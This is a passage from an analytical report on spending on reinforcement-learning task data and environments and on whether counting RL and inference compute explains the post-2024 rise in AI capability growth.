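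Even the most expensive of these tasks costs about a twentieth as much as the cheapest expert-made one. This comparison overstates AI's cost advantage, because most of the AI figures cover only language model usage, while a supplier's price includes salaries and profit. Rejected attempts can also multiply the cost. *EnactToM* needed about 13 attempts for each task it kept.

Combining existing environments is cheaper still. *CrossEnv* (2026) drew 51,566 candidate tasks from a pool of 100 environments, using an average of about 4,000 tokens to construct each candidate. At $15 per million tokens, that is about six cents per candidate, excluding the cost of writing and checking the final tasks.

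Automatic checks can show that a grader runs, but showing that it rewards the right thing is harder. In *SCALECUA*, 94.5% of the grading programs ran, and the rate fell most when the researchers removed an AI judge from the checks. About 17% of the environments in *GUI-GENESIS* failed the system's own verification, but the researchers kept the last version of each.

He and colleagues tested how far AI-made data can replace real data. In equal mixtures, an AI-made environment was worth about 60% to 70% of a real one, and an AI-made task a little over half. Performance fell 5% below that of real data alone once there were roughly nine AI-made environments for each real one, or about three AI-made tasks for each real task. They suggest that AI-made environments are the better substitute because running the code at every step exposes many errors.

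At these prices, a task half as useful is still worth buying to train a small model. But the largest runs by He and colleagues used only about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly twice the compute of Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage. A leading developer may spend hundreds or thousands of dollars training on each task, so poor tasks cost it much more. It also needs tasks that its best model usually fails, which are harder for another model to write and grade correctly.

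In January 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that AI companies were still mainly buying human-made data, and that people wrote most rubrics. But DeepSeek used automatically generated tasks for V3.2, which shows that a developer can make substantial progress without paying experts for every task. If other developers do the same, spending on tasks could fall even as the number of tasks rises. Part of the cost would then appear as R&D compute, because language models would write and check the tasks.

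## Financial records: total spending on task data and graders

No leading AI company publishes how many tasks it buys, so prices per task aren't enough to calculate total spending. Leaked budgets and suppliers' revenue suggest that developers spent between $0.9 billion and $5 billion on task data, environments and expert graders in 2025, and perhaps twice as much in 2026. OpenAI, the best-documented buyer, spent about a tenth as much on these as on R&D compute in 2024 and 2025.

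### What Anthropic and OpenAI planned

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. The news site ForkLog gives $1 billion as the upper limit and calls it a rumour. In both versions Anthropic had only discussed the sum, so its actual spending may have been much higher or lower.

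At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Copies of websites would use little of that money. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them, and 300 copies at $20,000 each would cost $6 million. If quality control limits supply as much as people in the industry say, Anthropic would have found it hard to spend the full $1 billion effectively within a year.

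OpenAI's spending plans changed greatly in a short time. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast that training data would cost $500 million "this year" and fall to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The forecast appears to date from 2024, because the revenue in it is far below what OpenAI earned in 2025. ForkLog reports a later plan to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030.

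The two forecasts for the end of the decade differ by a factor of 40. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since "training data" could include licensed text and leave out environments. PC Gamer guessed that the falling forecast reflected a plan to train more on AI-generated data. If so, OpenAI seems to have decided after the first reasoning models that it needed far more human work than it had expected.

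Company accounts don't establish how much either developer actually spent on task data and graders. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts research and development spending at roughly $19 billion, citing audited figures from the Financial Times. The planned $1 billion for experts and environments would be about 5% of that.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October. Published accounts of it give no separate cost for data, and EconoTimes reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense. Payments for data probably fall under R&D, which R&D World put at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If Anthropic was spending $1 billion a year on environments, that was about 5% of its R&D expense too.

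### Mercor's revenue

A supplier's revenue is firmer evidence than a budget because it shows what customers paid. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Revenue in 2025 was therefore about $361 million, and average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.4 times the 2025 average. Mercor's revenue in 2024 was about $10 million, according to The Information.

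茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, mistakenly presents the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which makes the company's expansion look much slower than it was. The article also reports, from the same documents, a revenue pace of $2 billion a year in June and a company forecast of $2.8 billion by the end of December.

These annualised figures multiply a single month by twelve, so they overstate a fast-growing company's revenue for the year. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $3 billion at the end of October. If it rose evenly from $2 billion at the end of June and then stayed at $3 billion, Mercor will earn about $1.3 billion in the second half of 2026 and $1.9 billion in the full year. The company's forecast implies about $1.8 billion for the year. Both totals are at least five times its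 2025 revenue.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its biggest customers. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which came to about $410 million in those six months. At the average rate of $86 an hour that Mercor stated in January, this would pay for 4.8 million hours of work, equivalent to 4,800 people working full-time for half a year.

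However, Mercor's growth is a poor guide to the growth of the market. SemiAnalysis reports that business had been moving away from Scale AI, an older supplier, which left a large gap in the market. Meta suspended its work with Mercor in 2026 after a security breach, and may have taken its budget to a competitor. Such moves change the suppliers' revenue without changing developers' total spending. Mercor also announced in July that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs RL environments, and any sales that come with Deeptune will look like growth in Mercor's accounts.

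### The rest of the market

Surge AI reportedly had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, more than 100 times Mercor's, so developers were already paying large sums for human data when Mercor was tiny. Scale AI, Turing, Handshake and Snorkel also sell to AI companies, and any estimate of total spending requires assumptions about their sales.

The specialist environment start-ups were probably a small part of the market at the beginning of 2026. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, according to Barber and Denain. If the 35 or so companies that SemiAnalysis counted had two customers each, and each customer paid $1 million a quarter:

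35 companies × 2 customers × $1 million × 4 quarters = $280 million a year

If each start-up has one customer paying $400,000 a quarter, the total falls to $56 million. If each has three customers paying $3 million a quarter, it rises to about $1.3 billion. Anthropic's $1 billion would therefore have taken up most or all of what these start-ups could sell, unless much of it went to larger suppliers or to Anthropic's own teams. The Information reported in April 2026 that one of the start-ups, Fleet, had reached a valuation of $750 million, but that figure reflects investors' expectations that sales will grow and is weak evidence of current spending.

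Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. Six of them reportedly spend a total of about $500 million a year, a figure that does not separate environments from other data. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

The public accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, allow a partial check on the $500 million. Epoch AI divided their expenses into computing, staff and everything else. "Everything else" came to $86 million at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $48 million at Z.ai in the first six. It probably includes purchased data, along with marketing and office costs. If so, purchased data cost at most about 60% as much as R&D compute at MiniMax and 26% as much at Z.ai, and the true shares are presumably much lower.

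An equal split of the $500 million would be $83 million per company. That would use up most of "everything else" at either MiniMax or Z.ai, even after scaling their figures to a full year. If the reported total is right, larger Chinese companies probably pay most of it, or spending has risen sharply since 2025.

### From revenue to an input

Suppliers' revenue includes more than spending on training tasks. Some of it pays for evaluation, though this matters little for the environment start-ups. An employee of one told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Revenue is a worse measure for the big suppliers, which also sell older kinds of labelling, such as choosing the better of two answers. Developers used that work before reasoning models existed, so it shouldn't count as a new input.

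Mercor also has customers that don't build foundation models. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) lists application companies and Fortune 500 companies among the buyers. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, was announcing a $750 million funding round, so the post stresses how broad the demand is. But Mercor also forecasts in its financial documents that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If that happens, its revenue will be a much worse proxy for spending on training than it is now.

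Suppliers' revenue understates total spending on task data and graders because it excludes what developers pay their own engineers and directly hired experts to do this work. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies had recently brought "substantially more" of it in-house. If so, suppliers' revenue also understates the growth in spending.

Mercor's customers paid it $614 million, and about $410 million of that went to its expert contractors. Adding the two amounts would count the contractors' pay twice and give a total of just over $1 billion.

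Spending can also rise without any increase in the work done. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% next year. Each dollar from a customer therefore buys less expert time. Hourly pay may be rising too. ForkLog, drawing on the supplier Labelbox, expected top experts' rates to reach $150 to $250 an hour within eighteen months. At the time of that forecast, fewer than 10% of Labelbox's contractors earned more than $120 an hour.

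### A low and a high estimate

The low estimate counts half of Surge's 2024 revenue, to exclude older labelling and evaluation, and assumes this amount has not grown since. It also counts the 91% of Mercor's revenue that comes from model developers, but excludes all other suppliers and in-house work.

The high estimate counts all of Surge's and Mercor's revenue. It assumes that the remaining suppliers together sold as much as Surge in 2024, that both amounts then grew by 50% a year, and that in-house work adds a quarter to the total. None of these assumptions comes from a company's accounts. All figures are in billions of dollars, and those for 2026 include a projection for the last weeks of the year.

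| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Industry total, low | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Industry total, high | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 |

The low figures are probably too low. OpenAI planned to spend more in 2025 than the low total for the whole industry, and Anthropic was discussing spending a similar sum over a period that began only a few months before the year ended. The high figures are harder to check because they depend mostly on companies that haven't published their revenue.

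Spending on human data grows by a factor of 1.9 a year in the low case and 1.75 in the high case. These rates are rough, because all of the growth in the low case comes from Mercor and much of the growth in the high case is assumed. They may also understate growth in the spending that matters most for RL. If developers replaced simple comparisons of answers with graded tasks, spending on those tasks grew faster than the total.

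### Small beside R&D compute

Only OpenAI has figures for both inputs over several years. The 2026 figure for data spending is interpolated, assuming steady growth of about 52% a year from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030.

| Year | Data and experts | R&D compute | Data as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $8 billion to $9 billion | 11% to 13% |
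| 2026, older compute forecast | $1.5 billion | $19 billion | 8% |
| 2026, newer compute forecast | $1.5 billion | $32 billion | 5% |

The $9 billion and $19 billion come from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, and the $32 billion from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Both articles refer to spending on training, which seems to mean much the same as R&D compute. OpenAI may have raised its data budget along with its compute budget, in which case 5% is too low. But to keep the share at 11%, it would have had to spend about $3.5 billion on data in 2026, more than the low estimate for the entire industry.

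Data spending is also a small share of OpenAI's longer-range plans. The company expected to spend nearly $440 billion on training through 2030. If its annual data spending grew steadily towards $8 billion, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $21 billion, or roughly 5% of the planned training spending.

Anthropic's share may have been higher. Barber and Denain conclude that computing will still cost far more than environments, but they compare Anthropic's $1 billion with OpenAI's much larger compute budget. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so $1 billion would have been 24% of that. However, most of the year under discussion fell in 2026, when Anthropic's computing grew quickly. If R&D kept its 2025 share of compute spending, 60%, Anthropic spent about $5.4 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, and $1 billion a year would be about 9% of that annual rate.

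The whole industry's spending on data in 2025 was between 8% and 41% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on R&D compute. The true share must be lower, because the comparison includes data bought by Google, Meta and other developers but excludes their spending on compute.

Adding a data cost of this size to all R&D compute hardly changes the growth of total inputs. With data included, OpenAI's total is $5.5 billion for 2024 and about $9 billion for 2025, which raises the growth factor only from 1.6 to 1.64.

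This changes little if we count the stock of reusable tasks instead of annual spending. If a quarter of the stock becomes obsolete each year, the spending in the table would give OpenAI a stock worth $0.5 billion in 2024, $1.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in 2026, a fivefold rise. That overstates the growth because it leaves out data OpenAI bought before 2024. Even the overstated growth is slower than that of R&D compute, which the newer forecast implies will rise more than sixfold over the same two years.

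Spending on data looks much larger when compared with the cost of the final training runs of released models. In 2024, those runs cost OpenAI about $500 million, the same as its forecast for data spending. A year later, the planned $1 billion for experts and environments was about four times the estimated cost of training GPT-5. Not all of that spending should be attributed to GPT-5, because some of the data was for other models and developers reuse it. But counting only the cost of final runs leaves out data spending that is at least as large.

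Task data therefore adds too little to total spending to explain the faster growth in capability. It could still matter more than its cost suggests, because RL compute is largely wasted without suitable tasks. So it makes sense to track tasks separately from compute, preferably by the number and variety of working tasks, since spending also reflects exclusive contracts, suppliers' margins and experts' pay.

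## Accounting exercise: does counting RL remove the rise in returns?

Task data adds little to total spending, so the size of the correction depends mainly on compute and how one counts it. Adding RL operations to pre-training operations removes only a small part of the rise in returns, at least while RL was a small stage. Treating RL as a separate input with its own rate of return could remove anything from a modest part of the rise to all of it. Counting all development spending lowers the apparent returns, but the available figures show no sign that this spending began to grow faster in 2024.

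### What ten times more pre-training buys

Each version of the calculation needs an exchange rate between compute and capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides one for pre-training. It compares Llama models of different sizes within three generations, because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe, and fits a straight line to each:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + a constant for the quality of the recipe

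The average slope, k, is 0.168 on the paper's own scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit on the paper's scale is worth about 23.8 ECI points. The gain from ten times more compute is then:

0.168 × 2.303 × 23.8 ≈ 9.2 ECI points

The slopes for the three generations give values from 6.6 to 11 points, and the residual depends heavily on which slope is used. The paper finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 4 a year with the steepest slope and by a factor of 20 with the shallowest. The Llama models are also weaker than the leading commercial models, whose exchange rate may differ.

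Epoch AI's two analyses of the ECI put the rise in pace at 7.2 and 8 points a year. The exercise uses 7.5, which lies between them and keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Adding the operations together

If RL goes from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, as in Ord's example of the step from o1 to o3, total training compute rises by 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times pre-training compute. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 0.3 points. The actual difference between o1 and o3 is 4.4 points, according to Epoch AI, so counting RL barely changes the residual.

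The same tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute much more when RL starts from a higher share of that total. The shares in the table are assumptions, and pre-training compute stays constant.

| RL as a share of pre-training | Increase in total compute | Expected gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | less than 0.1 |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 0.3 |
| 10% to 100% | 82% | 2.4 |
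| 100% to 1,000% | 450% (5.5 times as much) | 6.8 |

A developer that raised RL compute from 1% of pretraining compute to parity within a single year would gain 2.7 points, or 36% of the rise in pace. It would have to double its total training compute again to gain as much the following year, which would take about twice as much additional compute as the first doubling.

RL looks larger when measured in dollars instead of operations, because it uses chips less efficiently. If each RL operation costs seven times as much as a pre-training operation, near the top of the range of estimates, increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training operations raises the total cost by 59%. That increase corresponds to 1.9 points, still less than half of the gain from o1 to o3.

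This count resembles conventional growth accounting, which weights each input's growth by its share of total cost. Economists justify those weights by assuming that firms divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each input brings the same return. If AI developers were using far too little RL in 2024, that assumption fails, and RL's small share of the cost is a poor measure of its contribution.

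### RL as an input of its own

The alternative is to give RL its own term:

capability growth = a × growth of pre-training + b × growth of RL + residual

Growth is measured in powers of ten, so a tenfold increase counts as 1 and a thousandfold increase as 3. The coefficient a is the 9.2 points from the Llama models, and b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in RL.

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much RL compute. Three such steps in a year would increase RL compute a thousandfold. If each tenfold increase adds b = 2.5 points, RL would add 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 points a year, and the whole rise in pace would disappear from the residual. For this to happen, a tenfold increase in RL compute would need to add only about a quarter as many points as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

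The thousandfold rate comes from a single observed jump, and the time between two releases may differ from the time between two training runs. Epoch AI's projection of the growth of reasoning training allowed for a tenfold increase every three to five months. A slower rate requires a higher b, as this illustration shows.

| RL growth in a year | Time per tenfold increase | b needed to absorb 7.5 points |
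|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7.5 |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 3.8 |
| 250-fold | 5 months | 3.1 |
| 1,000-fold | 4 months | 2.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 3 months | 1.9 |

The table also assumes that pre-training grew at the same rate before and after the change of pace. If its growth slowed from fourfold to 1.6-fold a year, pre-training contributed 3.7 points a year less than before. RL would then have to account for 11.2 points, and b would have to be 3.7 even with thousandfold growth in RL compute.

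Total growth since the start gives a rough check that doesn't depend on the four-month gap. Ord estimates that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025. By then, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was about 14 points above the extended line for other models. Dividing 14 points by six powers of ten gives a b of about 2.3. If the increase was only a thousandfold, b is 4.7. Both results include the initial jump as well as the steeper slope.

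### Why the trend can't supply b

A b of 2.5 fits the trend perfectly only because it was chosen to. For any growth rate, some value of b accounts for the whole rise, so the fit is no evidence that RL caused it. If the number of start-ups selling RL environments had grown fivefold a year, for example, a coefficient of 10.7 points per tenfold increase in start-ups would explain the rise equally well.

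More data on the trend would do little to separate the effects of RL, inference compute and written reasoning, because all three expanded within the same few months. *A Rosetta Stone* faced a similar problem with pre-training, where compute and algorithms had improved together for years, and addressed it by comparing models with a shared recipe. The equivalent for RL would be index scores for one model at several stages of RL, with answer length held fixed, but none of the leading companies has published these.

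### Outside evidence on b

Ord's exchange rates give an estimate of b that doesn't use the ECI trend. They equate a hundredfold increase in pre-training with a millionfold increase in RL, so 2a = 6b, and b is a third of a. With a at 9.2, b is about 3.1, or between 2.2 and 3.7 across the three Llama generations. Ord presents this as evidence that RL scales badly, and it is, but if RL compute grew a hundredfold a year, it would still add 6.1 points a year, or four fifths of the rise. The estimate comes from competition maths and two older studies of inference, one of which used board games, so its relevance to a broad index is uncertain.

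OpenAI's curve for o1 comes closer to a controlled experiment, but it shows AIME scores, and converting them depends on how steeply they rise with capability. If they rise as steeply as scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the increase from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in RL implies a b of about 3.3. If they rise only as steeply as WeirdML scores, b is about 8.5. Either value probably overstates RL's effect on the whole index, because developers trained heavily on maths.

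o3 used ten times more RL than o1 and scored 4.4 points higher on the ECI. At the old pace of 6 points a year, other improvements would have added 2 points in the four months between them, which leaves 2.4 for RL. This is very close to the value needed for thousandfold growth, but both models are among the record-setters that define the trend, so the comparison adds little independent evidence.

Grok 4 and two DeepSeek models did not set records, which makes them a better check. Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3 and scored 7.8 points higher. Subtracting three months of progress at the old pace leaves 6.3 points as the estimate of b. xAI also reported a sixfold gain in training efficiency, and treating this as extra RL compute reduces b to 3.6. But Epoch AI gives Grok 3 a lower score than the smaller Grok 3 mini, so it may have tested Grok 3 without long reasoning. In that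 case, part of the 7.8-point difference would come from longer reasoning.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6.8 points more than R1 after about ten months. If its RL took 10% as much chip time as V3's pre-training, RL compute grew only 1.8-fold from R1. Other progress at the old pace would account for 5.2 points, and the remaining 1.6 imply a b of 5.9. If RL took 20%, b falls to 2.8. The uncertainty in the two scores is larger than 1.6 points, so this comparison can't distinguish between these values of b. It does show that a company could match the old pace of the leading models with little growth in RL compute.

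Epoch AI, which has a much more favourable view of RL, thinks that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute when reasoning models first appeared. That would make b at least 9.2, so o3, with ten times more RL, should have scored at least 9.2 points above o1. The largest gap that the two models' 90% intervals allow is 7.6 points. Epoch's claim may have been true of the first increases in RL compute, but it doesn't seem to hold for this later one.

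| Evidence | Implied b | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's exchange rates | 3.1 | mostly maths, and old estimates for inference |
| OpenAI's RL curve for o1 | 3.3 to 8.5 | the AIME's steepness is assumed |
| o1 to o3 | 2.4 | inference also grew, and both models are on the trend |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 3.6 to 6.3 | Grok 3 may have answered without long reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1 to V3.2 | 2.8 to 5.9 | the difference is smaller than the error |
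| Epoch AI's view of early RL | at least 9.2 | too high for the step from o1 to o3 |

Values of b between 2.4 and 6 look reasonable if we ignore inference compute. With these values, counting RL would remove between two thirds and all of the rise in returns if RL compute grew a hundredfold, and between a third and four fifths if it grew tenfold. The result therefore depends as much on how fast RL compute grew as on b, and outsiders don't know either well.

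### Where a two-input formula fails

The formula can't describe the start of RL training. Growth from zero is infinite on a logarithmic scale, and nobody would expect going from $100 to $1,000 of RL to add the same 2.5 points as going from $1 million to $10 million. R1 scores 6.6 points more than the original V3, but RL for reasoning began from almost nothing, so we can't use that difference to calculate the gain per tenfold increase. The curves from controlled experiments also flatten eventually, so b can at best be an average over some middle range.

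The formula also adds the effects of pre-training and RL as if they were independent. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this assumption with small language models and artificial tasks that required combining several skills. RL failed to improve some models that could carry out every skill reliably but never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the skills, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and RL then improved them substantially. The same amount of RL compute could therefore produce no gain or a large one, depending on the training that came before it.

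*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found something similar in a large set of public models. The best scores reached after post-training rise steadily with pre-training compute, while the scores of the untuned models often don't. The gap between the two varies by task. Better pre-training can therefore raise the scores a model can reach after post-training without raising its scores beforehand, and an additive formula would count the later gain as an effect of post-training.

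Finally, b changes when the method does. Epoch AI notes that in one set of experiments, a better RL recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. If b rose from 1.5 to 3 while RL compute grew a hundredfold, RL would contribute 6 points instead of 3. The extra 3 points would come from better technique, but the formula would attribute all 6 to compute.

### Counting everything spent on development

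A total for all development, including task data, has an advantage over both earlier counts because it doesn't require separating RL from the rest.

Recent returns look much lower when all R&D compute is counted. If capability rises by 14 points a year and only compute for final training runs is counted, growing 1.6-fold a year, the return is 69 points per tenfold increase in compute. Using OpenAI's R&D compute instead, which grew between 2.2-fold and threefold in 2025, lowers the return to between 29 and 41 points. Including task data hardly changes the result.

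This count gives a lower return, but to see whether it also gives a smaller rise in returns, we have to apply it to the years before reasoning models too. If R&D compute was growing just as fast then, 6 points a year would mean a return of 13 to 18 points per tenfold increase, and returns would still have more than doubled. Compute growth could explain the whole change of pace only if OpenAI's R&D compute had grown just 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year before reasoning models, which is hard to believe because the company was expanding rapidly after the release of ChatGPT.

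Anthropic's figures, which go back a little further, show compute spending, including inference, rising from $433 million in 2023 to about $6.8 billion in 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. In the first half of 2026 it was 3.8 times as high as a year earlier. These figures show no jump in growth, although the two-year interval spans the change of pace and could hide one. The mix of work may have changed too. A company that moved its experiments from pre-training to RL could have got more from the same budget.

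*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the wider count of compute furthest, because it treats better algorithms as the product of experiments that also need compute. In its model, growth in METR's time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This leaves little of the long-run trend to be explained by algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that the assumption linking algorithmic progress to compute is contestable.

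However, the model makes the change of pace in 2024 harder to explain. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon became 40% faster. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing sevenfold a year (4 to the power of 1.4) to produce that change under the model. On METR's own figures, in which the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, it would have had to grow about 21-fold a year. The known budgets fall far short of that growth. Either compute was used differently, or something happened that the model leaves out.

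### What published estimates put in the residual

Studies of algorithmic progress usually express the residual as a yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. On Epoch AI's later trend lines, if recorded training compute grew 1.6-fold a year throughout, it accounts for 1.9 points a year in both periods, and the residual rises from 4.1 points a year to 12.1. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, these residuals are equivalent to efficiency improving 2.8-fold a year in the first period and 21-fold a year in the second.

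Published estimates show a similar gap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, finds a yearly efficiency gain of 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. It contrasts this with the threefold yearly gain in pre-training efficiency that Ho and colleagues found using data from 2012 to 2023. The newer estimate measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other models reach an existing level with less compute, which may be easier than advancing the frontier. Still, one would expect a sudden increase of this size if a new input had gone uncounted.

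Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. It finds that none of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, and that there is too little public data on post-training compute to calculate a trend. This lack of data is also the main obstacle to fitting a formula with RL as a separate input.

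| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Equivalent in ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | 6-fold | 7.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 9.2 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 11 to 16 |

Comparing individual models can give absurd rates of progress, because differences between companies' methods get counted as progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

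Several researchers have tried to divide the residual in other ways. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) separates compute, algorithms and data, and argues that data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress, but it relies on experience and doesn't offer detailed evidence. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds an algorithmic gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. That gain would be worth 1.9 ECI points a year, far below the total residual.

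Part of the residual may also come from growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some inventions save more compute at larger scales. For example, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer that only trains larger models therefore appears to make steady algorithmic progress. But this effect can't explain much of the rise after 2024, when the training compute of leading models grew slowly. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely explanation for that period.

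These disagreements also affect forecasts of AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Research keeps accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that progress differ by an order of magnitude. If a high estimate includes the effect of uncounted RL compute, it overstates how fast efficiency would improve once compute stopped growing.

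### An underused input

The best argument for treating RL as a missing input is that developers had been using far too little of it. With a at 9.2 and b at 2.5, an operation used for RL adds 27 times as much capability as one used for pre-training when RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute. At 10% it adds 2.7 times as much, and at 27% the two are equal. A company could make large gains by raising RL compute toward that level, with hardly any increase in its total budget and no improvement in its methods.

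This fits Amodei's description of huge gains from the first million dollars, and the fact that developers moved compute into RL as quickly as they could. It would also explain the high apparent returns to total compute in 2024 and 2025. Those returns would have come from correcting a bad division of the compute budget, and they would shrink as the division improved.

xAI's decision to make RL about as large as pre-training suggests that it expected b to be close to a, if its chart measured operations and it chose the split well. That would make the case for an underused input even stronger. But xAI may have misjudged the best split, or found it easier to add RL than to train a larger base model.

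### A technique that made RL worthwhile

The main objection to calling RL an underused input is that developers were already using it on language models before 2024. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, at little cost. If that older method had offered 2.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a company could have gained 7.5 points by scaling it up a thousandfold. Developers didn't do so, probably because prolonged training against a preference model stops helping. On this view, b was close to zero until someone found a better method, and the increase in b is technical progress.

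The early results support this view. o1 improved about as much as it would have with ten times more pre-training, but Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than 20% more training compute. Some of the improvement came from longer answers. Epoch AI has also left open whether innovations in data or algorithms caused most of the progress in reasoning models.

But the new technique needed large pre-trained models. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only at about the scale of GPT-4. One possible reason, suggested by Qu's experiments, is that RL needs at least some complete solutions to reinforce. Years of spending on pre-training therefore deserve part of the credit for the technique.

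People who attribute the rise to better technique and people who attribute it to uncounted RL compute can agree on all of these facts. They disagree about what would have happened if only one of the two had changed. It seems likely that the methods of 2022 would have gained little from the RL compute of 2025, and that o1's method would have stalled without more compute. If so, both were essential, and neither explains the whole gain.

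Of the 14-point gap in November 2025, about 5 points were there when the first reasoning models came out, and the other 9 came from the steeper slope. A rough division that assigns the initial jump to technique and the slope to RL compute would give technique about a third of the gap. That share is probably too low, because methods kept improving after o1, as xAI's reported sixfold efficiency gain shows.

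### Thinking time as the larger omission

Inference compute may have contributed more than RL compute. It is not an input to making a model, so a fair measure of returns would compare models at the same inference compute. The ECI combines scores without holding inference compute fixed, so growth in thinking time looks like a higher return to training.

Ord's exchange rates also give a coefficient for inference. If a thousandfold increase in inference equals a hundredfold increase in pre-training, ten times more inference is worth 6.1 points, twice as much as ten times more RL. Omitting inference then matters more than omitting RL, unless RL grew by more than the square of the growth in inference (more than a hundredfold if inference grew tenfold).

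Between o1 and o3, OpenAI increased both RL and inference compute about tenfold. The two coefficients predict a gain of 9.2 points, more than double the actual 4.4, so they are probably too high for a broad index. Scaling them down in proportion to match the actual gain attributes 2.9 points to inference and 1.5 to RL. With a b of 1.5, RL would account for 59% of the rise in pace if RL compute grew a thousandfold and 39% if it grew a hundredfold. Even these shares may be too high, because the calculation attributes none of the gain to better technique between the two models.

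The growth of inference compute is also uncertain. The price of running leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If inference compute grew at the same rate, it would contribute 1.4 to 3.6 points a year under the lower coefficient. But prices also reflect larger models and profit margins. Inference compute may also have been growing before 2024, in which case less of its contribution would count towards the change of pace.

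Inference can't explain everything, because newer models solved a wider range of tasks than older ones when McFadyen and colleagues gave them equal token budgets. But those tests included only models from 2025 onward, so they don't show how much of the original jump in 2024 would have remained at equal thinking time.

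## Forecasts checked: did progress slow when cheap RL growth should have ended?

If RL drove the gains after 2024 because RL compute was growing quickly from a tiny base, progress should have slowed once RL used about as much compute as pre-training. After that, a company can expand RL only about as fast as its total compute. Two forecasts from 2025 imply dates when RL would reach that point, and most of those dates have passed without a lasting slowdown. This is evidence against the simplest version of the missing-input hypothesis, in which growing RL compute explains nearly all of the faster progress. But other inputs changed in the same period, and outsiders don't know how large the RL runs were.

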